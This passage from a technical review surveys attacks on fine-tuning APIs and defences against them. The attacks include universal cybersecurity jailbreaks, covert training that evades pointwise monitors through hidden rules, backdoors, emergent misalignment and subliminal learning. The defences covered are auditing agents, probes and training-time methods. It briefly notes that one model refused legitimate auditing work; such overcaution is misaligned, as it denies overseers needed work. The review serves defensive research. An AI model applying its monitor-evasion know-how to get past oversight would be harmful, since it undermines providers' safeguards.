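| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Checking the prompt as well as the answer helped much less in cybersecurity, assuming the last column counts an example as detected when either check flags it. Individually, the two checks missed 25.1% and 20.2% of the cybersecurity examples. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 5% would have escaped both, but 19.4% did, so the checks evidently miss mostly the same cases. OpenAI doesn't report false positive rates alongside these figures, so it is hard to tell how much detection it gave up to avoid false alarms.

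Outside tests suggest that experts can still jailbreak these systems to get help with malicious cybersecurity requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the institute's test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop, and the institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix.

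The institute then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

An ordinary attacker would probably need longer, because the institute's testers received the exact wording of the rules, the monitoring model's reasoning, and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Participants in Anthropic's public test got a similar but much smaller advantage from the automated grader. The institute's greater access may also explain why FAR.AI, using publicly documented techniques, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards seem to stop familiar attacks well but to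 do worse against experts who can study them, as the whole-prompt perplexity filter did in 2024.

The institute's results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity is probably harder to guard, since attackers and defenders often ask for the same work. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its public release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

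For biology, OpenAI's account mentions no universal jailbreak by the institute, but it doesn't say how thoroughly the institute looked for one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether the model could tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. SecureBio and OpenAI may define high-risk biology differently, so the 66% isn't directly comparable with the 94.8% in OpenAI's own test.

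OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without its monitors suggest a deliberate trade-off. The model responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous biology prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it avoided wrongly refusing 98.9% of the harmless ones, up from 91.7%.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

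## From 2025: training examples that are harmless one by one

The disguised training examples of 2024 passed OpenAI's upload screen because the classifier couldn't read them, but they still looked odd. In February 2025, Davies and colleagues argued that an attacker doesn't need the disguise. If the provider's rules permit every training example and every later exchange, and all are typical of the model, no detector that judges them one at a time can stop the misuse.

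Halawi and colleagues had expected attackers to develop subtler disguises and defenders to develop more capable monitors, each repeatedly overtaking the other. That is roughly what happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded disguises that had defeated GPT-4. Davies and colleagues think a defender who only looks at single examples will lose this race. Their examples contain no disguised content, so a more capable monitor that still checks them one at a time would not detect anything more.

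### What the claim assumes

Most of the safeguards that providers had put on fine-tuning by then were pointwise. These include classifiers that score each row of an upload and monitors that check each exchange with the finished model. A limit on the share of flagged rows is also pointwise, because it only counts rows that the classifier flagged individually.

Davies and colleagues define two properties an exchange needs to escape this kind of detection. It is benign if both the user and the model follow the provider's rules. It is unsuspicious if the original model, before any fine-tuning, would have given the same answer with fairly high probability. The second property applies the idea behind the perplexity filter to the model's answers. An exchange with both properties passes a test for harm and a test for unusual text, whereas the 2024 attack was designed to pass only a test for harm.

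The argument rests on two assumptions:

- The provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text. OpenAI's published rules, for example, let its models translate, summarise or classify such text if the answer adds no significant new information.
- The model has several ordinary ways of answering the same request. This is true of nearly any chat model, because it chooses its words partly at random.

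Suppose, then, that an attacker's examples, taken singly, look just like those of honest customers who do the same kind of work. A pointwise detector will flag the same share of both, wherever the provider sets the threshold. The detection rate d equals the false positive rate f, and the earlier formula for the share of flags that are right becomes

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·d) = b

which is just the share of exchanges that are malicious. With 100 malicious exchanges in a million, one flag in 10,000 would be right, and the provider could do as well by picking exchanges at random.

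### What the monitors flagged

Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service with two versions of the attack. The data for both passed OpenAI's upload screening, although the screening flagged the explosives questions in the readable version of Halawi and colleagues' attack. Davies and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model 61 forbidden multiple-choice questions about explosives and 39 about copyright violation, and gave the exchanges to the same o1-mini monitors as before. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly with no monitor and with the rule and suspicion monitors together.

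| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted exchanges, version 1 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted exchanges, version 2 | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Random-looking text (2024) | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Readable but odd text (2024) | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

The rule monitor alone flagged none of the 100 exchanges in version 1 and one in version 2. Adding the suspicion monitor reduced the attacker's correct answers by one in version 1 and by 15 in version 2. The tests are small, so zero flags in 100 exchanges is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 3%, but the gap between the new attack and the old one is far too wide to be due to chance.

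Davies and colleagues attribute the 15 lost answers to monitor error. The monitor's explanations often cited the harmful text in the prompt, which the rules allowed, and one suggested that the harmless request might be cover for it. That guess was correct, but any evidence the monitor had for it would also appear in an honest exchange of the same kind, so the monitor would presumably flag honest customers about as often.

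The attack also seems to have reduced the model's ability only slightly, unlike the disguises that lowered Claude's science scores. Davies and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning only teaches the model a new way to express an answer it has already worked out. But the questions were an easy test of this, because the researchers kept only those on which several leading models agreed.

A stricter upload screen wouldn't have solved the problem. When Davies and colleagues removed all harmful text from the training data, the fine-tuned models still answered most of the forbidden questions. The suspicion monitor blocked 19.7% of the explosives exchanges in one version of this test and none in the other.

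### Why the evidence is in the set

The following toy case is an illustration, not a description of the attack. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with wording A or wording B, equally often, and each question has some yes-or-no feature. In an honest file, the wording is unrelated to the feature. In an attacker's file, a hidden rule always pairs "yes" with one wording and "no" with the other. The defender considers both possible pairings equally likely.

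In a single example, the feature might be "yes" and the wording A. If the file is honest, wording A had a probability of 1/2. If the file follows a rule, the probability is also 1/2, because half of the possible rules would have produced A. The example is equally probable either way, so even a detector with unlimited intelligence could not use it alone to tell which kind of file it came from.

With n examples the two explanations come apart. In an honest file, any particular series of n wordings has probability (1/2)ⁿ. In a file with a rule, the direction of the rule settles every wording, so a series that fits one of the two directions has probability 1/2. The evidence for a rule is the ratio of the two:

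(1/2) / (1/2)ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁻¹

Eleven consistent examples therefore favour a rule by 1,024 to 1, although each of them alone favours nothing.

This assumes that the defender knows which feature to check. If a million features are possible, some will fit by coincidence. The last column below shows how many meaningless features would fit perfectly, on average, if the features were independent and each was equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

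| Examples | Evidence for a rule on one given feature | Features out of a million that fit by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 500,000 |
| 11 | 1,024 to 1 | about 977 |
| 21 | about 1 million to 1 | about 1 |
| 31 | about 1 billion to 1 | about 0.001 |

Searching a million features takes about 20 more examples, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. That is a small addition to a fine-tuning file, which often contains hundreds or thousands of examples.

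As with any detector, attackers are harder to identify when they are rare. If one customer in 10,000 uses such a rule, evidence of 1,024 to 1 leaves only about a 9% chance that a given customer is one of them. Ten more examples raise that chance to about 99%. Noise weakens the evidence too. If the wording follows the feature only three times in four, each example provides on average about a fifth as much evidence, so the defender needs about five times as many. The noise also reduces the information each answer conveys to the attacker, to about a fifth.

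Two difficulties would remain even with more examples. First, the defender has to think of the right feature, and it may be one that only someone who can answer the forbidden question would notice. Second, finding a hidden rule in the training data doesn't prove misuse, so someone still has to work out the rule's purpose. A law firm might well train its assistant to answer clients formally and colleagues informally, and a search for hidden regularities would find that rule with overwhelming confidence.

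### How far the argument reaches

Davies and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, which limits what an attacker gets from each exchange. A choice among four options conveys two bits. Spelling out a 500-letter paragraph takes about 2,350 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely, or nearly 1,200 exchanges. The real number would be lower because English is predictable, and an attacker might get more than two bits at a time. Davies and colleagues outline an extension to free-form answers, but they didn't test it and say it might reduce the model's abilities. A novice who needs long, reliable instructions would still have a lot of work, and a long series of similar exchanges would give the provider more to compare.

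They don't consider it the most practical attack either, so they don't expect publication to raise the risk in the short term. Someone who wants a forbidden answer in 2025 has easier options, including a model whose weights are public. The result is valuable because it establishes a limit on a whole class of detectors, those that read only text and have no memory.

A linear probe might do better, because the internal activity of an honest model and of one that follows a hidden rule might differ even when the question and answer are the same. Davies and colleagues mention probes among the defences that future work should test. Whether a probe would recognise this attack is an open question, since harmful text in the prompt will affect an honest model's activity too.

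Comparing examples is the most direct response, but Davies and colleagues expect it to be difficult because files can be very large and later exchanges arrive among many unrelated ones. They also showed, with a smaller model, that an attacker can make the pattern harder to find with little loss of accuracy. They call this kind of attack a diffuse threat, in which individually harmless steps add up to an unacceptable result. Another of their examples is a large program in which someone plants many small flaws that only matter together. Auditing for such threats takes a lot of resources and tends to raise false alarms.

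A provider might instead try to make the assumptions false. It could forbid harmful text in both training data and later prompts. But much honest work requires such text. A company that moderates an online forum may want a model to sort thousands of threatening posts, a translator may have a violent document to translate, and an assistant that reads web pages can't choose what is on them. A ban would exclude these customers, or at least limit the service to those whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. I am less hopeful about making the other assumption false. A provider could rewrite every answer in standard wording, much as Jain and colleagues paraphrased prompts, but the content of a model's answers also varies, and a rewrite that preserves the content will preserve that variation.

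### Passing a filter and being harmless

Researchers who call training data "benign" may mean that a filter passed it, that its content is harmless, or that training on it leaves the model safe. The differences matter to a provider because data can have any one of these properties without the others.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign data as data that contains nothing harmful and no examples of refusals. Fine-tuning on such data can still weaken a model's refusals, as Pelrine and colleagues found with GPT-4, and later work suggests that some harmless data does far more damage than the rest. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports severe damage from unusual examples in otherwise ordinary datasets. In *Unleashing the Unseen* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues found that harmless data in a uniform style could remove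 the refusals of OpenAI's GPT models. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues reported that harmless questions with harmless answers could substantially weaken refusals in three open models.

In these studies, "harmless" partly means that another model classified the example as harmless. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful examples, and *Safety Offset Learning* reports discarding about 8.7% of the generated examples because WildGuard, a guard model, flagged the question or the answer. This precaution is sensible, but it guarantees that the remaining data passes at least one filter. *Safety Offset Learning* also points out that some datasets from earlier work on benign fine-tuning contain examples that content moderation flags, so harmful rows may explain part of the damage that researchers had attributed to harmless ones.

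Nobody has settled why harmless data weakens refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* lists a few outlying examples, overly aggressive training settings and the geometry of the model's weights as possible causes. It also proposes its own explanation, that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. Under all of these explanations, a filter for harmful content tests for the wrong property. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) aims to measure how much each example degrades a model's safety. That could help where individual examples do measurable damage, but it would help less against a hidden rule, because what the model learns from one example then depends on the others.

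Other defences may not stop these attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that a defence for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Wrong advice with broad effects

Some training data looks harmless because its subject is innocent, although its content is wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how such data affects a model trained on it. They built on a discovery by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave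 badly in general.

The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. One model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

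Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The difference may partly reflect the grading, since models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Either way, subtle errors are a problem for providers because they are harder to spot. A moderation classifier that looks for weapons or abuse is unlikely to flag bad advice about brakes. Catching it would require checking the advice against the correct answer.

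*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes the same distinction between wrong and harmless data, noting that benign versions of these datasets don't produce comparable misalignment. The distinction is less clear for text written by people. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to questions from a chemistry forum. Both caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Popular answers may contain errors, and Zhang and colleagues note that forgotten safety training may also play a part.

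The provider has a better chance of detecting the damage after training. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. In some cases it was active before tests of the model's answers showed misalignment. When a model had become misaligned from training on insecure code, further training on only about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Nobody had trained these models to hide the feature, so the results are most reassuring about customers who misalign a model by accident.

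### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data whose content is unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls and a person reading every row would find only numbers.

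Blank and colleagues explain this with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour when someone adds it. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activity in such a direction. The shift slightly affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers, and a student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift. To test this, the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote, and the effect nearly disappeared. When they reversed the corresponding change in a trained student, the student lost more than half of its acquired preference.

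Different models represent the same idea with different directions, so the explanation also accounts for why the numbers carry the trait mainly between copies of the same model. A customer of a fine-tuning service could meet that condition if the provider also lets them collect answers from the model they are about to train.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably. It depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them, and it disappears when the researchers train the whole model. It also depends on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions. The untrained model mentioned wolves in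 8.9% of its answers.

This fragility is only partly reassuring for providers. Fine-tuning services often use low-rank methods such as LoRA because they need little computing power. Nief and colleagues also note that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's service, whose training procedure isn't public. But most of this research concerns harmless preferences for animals, which is far from showing that someone could use number lists to remove a model's refusals.

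Blank and colleagues' results also suggest a way to look for such a trait. Adding the teacher's direction to the original model generally made the teacher's number lists more probable under that model. A provider that suspected a particular trait could therefore add the matching direction and check whether a customer's file became more probable. As with the hidden rule, the provider would have to guess what to look for, and it would need many rows to distinguish a small shift in probability from chance.

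## From late 2025: auditing the whole fine-tuning job

A provider searching a customer's file for a hidden rule or trait has to guess what to look for, then check the guess against many rows. An auditing agent, a language model with tools, can do both. It investigates a fine-tuning job before the customer gets the model, then gives the job a risk score. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested one on eight published attacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of harmless jobs, it flagged 56.2% of audits of malicious ones.

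### How an audit works

Earlier checks examined either the customer's file or the finished model, without using one to investigate the other. The auditing agent gets the file, the model as it was before training and the model as it is afterwards. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and gave it up to six tools, with which it could:

- read rows of the file, one at a time;
- have a smaller model go through the whole file in blocks of 100 rows and pick out suspicious ones;
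- put the same question to both models;
- run a standard safety test of 330 harmful requests;
- run an adapted version of that test, with different opening instructions or with a program that rewrites the requests and answers;
- write and run short programs, for example to decode text.

The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order. Suppose it reads a few rows and finds the same odd instruction at the start of each. It might then test whether this instruction switches off the model's refusals by sending both models a forbidden question, with and without the instruction. If only the fine-tuned model answers, and only with the instruction, the customer's training is the likely cause.

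The original model is an important control, because an instruction might work as a jailbreak without any fine-tuning. When the agent added such an instruction in one audit, the original model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the test's requests, and the fine-tuned model did so for 51.0%.

The agent finishes by giving a score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures. The provider decides which scores to flag. Egler and colleagues kept the agent's instructions general and named no particular attacks, so that it would also look for new ones.

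### Why a standard safety test misses conditional behaviour

Many fine-tuning attacks create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. A standard safety test sends every model the same forbidden requests, so a model with a backdoor passes unless those requests happen to meet the condition. Halawi and colleagues' model passed such a test.

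But the attacker has to teach the model the condition, and can only do that through the file. An agent that reads the file can look for the condition there, add it to the test and rerun the test. The table shows how much difference this made in five of the audits that Egler and colleagues reproduce.

| What sets off the behaviour | Harmful answers, ordinary conditions | Harmful answers, adapted test |
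|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the prompt | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| An opening instruction | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| A different opening instruction | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| An opening instruction that appears in 1% of the file | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Disguised text in readable English | 14.3% | 34.7% |

A model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless collection of instructions and answers, gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the requests in the standard test. The backdoored model in the first row scored lower without its phrase, so no threshold on the test could flag it and pass the Alpaca model. Before that fine-tuning, the Alpaca model scored 5.3%, partly because the test includes borderline requests, such as those for investment advice.

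Detectors have also become much better at reading the disguised text. GPT-4 failed to read it in 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4 learned both of Halawi and colleagues' disguises from a few rows of the file, wrote its own forbidden requests in them and decoded the answers.

### What each set of tools achieved

The test covered eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones. Two of the malicious jobs taught the model to comply after a special opening instruction, and a third hid examples of this kind in a file that was 99% harmless. Two used Halawi and colleagues' disguises. Two trained the model to write insecure code, one of them only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The last used number lists from a misaligned teacher model, as in subliminal learning. The harmless jobs used two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, data about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure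 code written as teaching examples.

OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged no rows in most of the malicious files. In the file with 1% malicious rows, it flagged only harmless ones.

Egler and colleagues trained all 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI began to wind down that service in May 2026 (Sawers, 2026), but any provider that holds the file and can query both models could use the method.

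They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so every row below is based on 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones. They report over 1,400 audits in total, although nine sets of tools at 260 audits each would make 2,340. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tools | Detection rate at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
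| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, summaries of the file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
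| All of these and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The dataset was the single most useful tool. Questions alone were nearly useless, because an agent needs the dataset to work out what to ask. The adapted test needs the dataset for the same reason, and the two worked well together.

Giving the agent more tools didn't always improve detection. When Egler and colleagues let it question the models as well as read the dataset, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell slightly, from 23.1% to 20.3%, and its AUROC also fell. The extra tools raised the scores of malicious jobs, but also those of some harmless ones.

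Many of those higher scores had a real basis. The Kashmiri model still refused harmful requests in English but sometimes answered them in Kashmiri, though its answers were mostly incoherent. The protein model answered questions about weapons that the original model had refused. The Alpaca model agreed to a harmful request that the original model had recognised and refused. An agent with more tools is better at finding such weakened refusals.

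The agent was therefore rating how dangerous the model was, while Egler and colleagues counted a flag as a false positive whenever the customer had no bad intent. They acknowledge this as a limitation of their problem setup. A provider would want to know about both malicious customers and damaged models, but it should respond to them differently. An honest customer whose model has lost some of its refusals needs a repaired model, and closing the account would be a mistake.

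### A detection rate that depends on one audit

With only 100 audits of harmless jobs, a 1% limit on false positives allows one false alarm. With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 audits of malicious jobs and one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs. With a threshold of 10, it would have flagged only 10 audits of malicious jobs, about 6%, and none of harmless jobs. If one more audit of a harmless job had scored 9, the stricter threshold would have been needed to stay within the limit.

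The last two rows of the table show the same fragility. Letting the agent run programs appears to raise the detection rate from 4.2% to 56.2% at 1% false positives. At 5% false positives, it raises the rate by less than one percentage point, and the AUROC doesn't change. Most of the increase at 1% probably comes from the scores of a few audits of harmless jobs rather than from the programs.

If the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate. They weren't independent, because they covered only five models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, such as the Kashmiri texts, so ordinary customers might set off fewer alarms. But five jobs can't represent everything that honest customers do.

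Malicious jobs are also likely to be rare. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, then 100,000 jobs include 100 malicious ones, of which the agent would catch about 56. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 harmless jobs, so about 5% of its flags would be correct. At the ends of the confidence interval for the false positive rate, about 65% or 1% would be correct. This range is too wide for planning, so a provider would have to measure the false positive rate on its own customers before acting on the scores.

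Cost is less of an obstacle. An audit that used only the dataset and questions took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. The full set of tools costs more, but a provider could probably still afford to audit every job. Paying people to review the flags would cost more than the audits, since reviewers would see about 18 false alarms for every malicious job.

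Repeating the audit may reduce the false alarms. A single agent sometimes fixates on a few examples, and its scores for the same model vary. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits and gave the results to another agent, which could read the full records and investigate further before giving a final score. Given only the dataset and questions, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. But with no false alarms in 100 audits, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the method costs at least ten times as much as a single audit.

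The final agent has to weigh the ten audits together rather than flag a job whenever any one of them does. If the audits were independent and each had a false positive rate of 1%, flagging on any single alarm would raise the rate to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Repeating the audit also can't correct an error that every audit makes.

### Which attacks were hardest to find

With all tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught every kind of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the file contained only number lists. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the standard test, compared with 5.3% for the original model, and the agent scored the job 6, below the threshold. When the agent did detect this attack, it was often because the instructions accompanying the numbers looked suspicious, not because it had found the trait in the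 numbers.

The file with 1% malicious rows was difficult because an agent that reads 20 random rows has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing a malicious one. The summaries largely solved this, because the smaller model read every row. Of the two disguises, the one in readable English was harder because the agent had to track word order over a longer text.

Sometimes the agent found the problem but gave it too low a score. In one audit of a model that had learned to write insecure code, the agent correctly described the fault but scored the job 8, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 9.

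Egler and colleagues didn't test the attack that Davies and colleagues built from permitted exchanges. Pointwise detection is limited because it doesn't compare rows. Egler and colleagues' agent can do so in principle, but it reads one row at a time and usually stops after about two dozen steps. The smaller model reads the whole file, but it is instructed to return suspicious rows, and that attack may contain none. It is therefore still unknown how well an auditing agent can find a pattern spread across harmless rows.

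An attacker who knows about the agent might also fill the file with material the agent can't understand or text meant to mislead it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The agent's own safeguards can also interfere with auditing. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus refused to work with material about weapons or with openly disguised text. Two other models did worse as auditors. One of them, OpenAI's o3, detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate using only the dataset and questions, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet.

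### Probes that work across fine-tuned models

Egler and colleagues expect their agent, which judges models only by their text, to do better with access to the models' internal activity. Linear probes, which read this activity, had already detected nearly all concealed requests in the August 2025 comparison. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* trained a single probe on activity from eight fine-tuned models together, and the probe also worked on models with other kinds of fine-tuning. This matters because a provider could hardly train a new probe for every customer.

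The probe's detection rates aren't comparable with the agent's, because the agent judges a whole job once, before the customer can use the model, while the probe judges each prompt during use. A missed job gives the attacker a model he can question as often as he likes, rather than the single answer he gets from a missed prompt.

Every disguised request in the test was harmful, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise disguise instead of harm. If so, a customer with an honest reason to encode text might trigger it.

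The researchers also examined how widely the evidence of harm is spread through the model's activity. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy, and the probes stayed better than chance until about the 300th. An attacker who trains a model to hide harm from one probe might therefore fail to hide it from the others, so a provider could keep several in reserve. The researchers didn't test this possibility.

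### Changing the training

A detector only flags jobs for the provider to reject or examine. But the provider also runs the training, and can change it so that harmful rows do less damage. *GradShield* (2026) sorts such defences by whether they act before, during or after the customer's training. Researchers often test them on files that mix ordinary rows with harmful ones written in plain words, which are easier to defend against than disguised rows or a hidden rule.

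Before customers fine-tune a model, the provider can try to make its refusals harder to remove. Vaccine, an early method, disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that the refusals survive later changes. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Vaccine makes the model worse at customers' tasks. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes a newer version of the approach and notes its basic difficulty, that the provider has to prepare the model without knowing what the customer's file will contain.

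A method called Lisa alternates during training between the provider's examples of refusals and the customer's data, and limits how far the weights can move at each switch. Li and colleagues report that it made models much less harmful even when only a tenth of the training steps used safety examples. But the provider has to run those steps on every job, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) criticizes the method for needing a lot of safety data.

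A provider can also keep the customer's rows but give the suspicious ones less influence. It then minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ

where Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits row i, and wᵢ is a small weight for a row that seems harmful. This is gentler than rejecting the file, since a false alarm costs an honest customer only part of one row's effect. SEAL, a method that Li and colleagues describe, learns the weights from a reference set of safe examples, so it may misjudge rows unlike anything in that set. *Antibody* (2026) also reduces the influence of harmful rows during training.

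Weighting whole rows works poorly when a row is only partly harmful. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang et al., 2026) found that guard models missed many more harmful examples when harmless text surrounded them. The paper proposes a training method that distinguishes between individual tokens, so that the model can learn the harmless part of a row without learning the harmful part. The method still requires the row to contain some harmful text.

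### Limiting how far the weights can move

Other defences restrict what training can change, whatever the file contains, which makes them attractive against data that no filter can recognise as harmful. One method penalises large changes to the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins, because safety training has been found to affect mostly those tokens. Li and colleagues report that this penalty struggles to prevent damage from harmful rows, and that an attack using only harmless rows also kept a high success rate against it.

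Another method, SaLoRA, limits the customer's changes to directions that don't disturb the activity linked to safety. Li and colleagues report that it preserved both safety and task performance better than ordinary LoRA. It doubles the storage needed for the weights that LoRA adds, but there are few of these compared with the whole model.

A provider can also freeze some weights. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026) studies this on open models, using training files with 5 to 100 harmful examples. Freezing helped when a few harmful examples got into a file by accident, but not against an attacker who could choose what share of the file was harmful.

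The protection from defences that act during training also tends to wear off as the model makes more passes through the customer's data, according to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Difficult tasks often need many passes, so a customer with a legitimate reason for long training may end up with a less safe model.

### Teaching the harm first, then removing it

In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) jailbreak the model before the customer's training starts. They use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider can attach and remove. While the adapter is attached, the model already gives harmful answers, so it has little left to learn from harmful rows in the customer's data.

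The formula for supervised fine-tuning explains why. If the model gives the target word probability p, the loss is −log p, and training raises the word's raw score in proportion to

1 − p

Suppose a refusing model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001. The push is 0.999, almost as strong as it can be. If the jailbroken model gives the same word a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02, about a fiftieth as strong. The adapter hasn't made the model better at the customer's own task, so the push from ordinary rows stays about as strong as before.

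Ham and colleagues checked this on a small Llama 3 model by measuring how strongly training data pushed the weights against a direction associated with safety. Both harmful answers and harmless maths problems pushed against it in the normal model. Neither had much effect on the jailbroken model's weights in that direction, although it could still learn from the maths problems about as well as the normal model could.

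The customer's training changes only a second adapter. Afterwards, the provider removes the jailbreaking adapter and adds a third, which it has trained in advance to restore refusals. To avoid spoiling the customer's task, it first takes out the parts of the third adapter that overlap with the customer's changes:

W_final = W_base + ½ · (W_U + (I − αQQᵀ) · W_R)

W_base is the original weights, W_U is the customer's adapter, and W_R is the adapter that restores refusals. The columns of Q are the main directions that the customer's training changed, I is the identity matrix, and α sets how much of the overlap to remove.

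Ham and colleagues report strong safety and task performance without needing safety examples during the customer's training. The provider trains its two adapters only once and reuses them for every customer. But the researchers' test files contained ordinary harmful questions and answers. A disguise that the jailbreaking adapter has never learned would still be new to the model, so the customer's adapter could presumably learn it.

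### Repair after training

Once training is over, a provider can try to repair the model by adjusting its weights or training it on a little more safety data. *GradShield* describes methods that project the customer's changes away from directions linked to safety, merge in weights from a safer model, or mask the weights that seem responsible. *Safety at One Shot* proposes a repair that needs only a single safety example. Similarly, the OpenAI team reversed emergent misalignment with a little harmless data. A repair that needs so little data would be especially useful for the Kashmiri and Alpaca customers, who damaged their models unintentionally.

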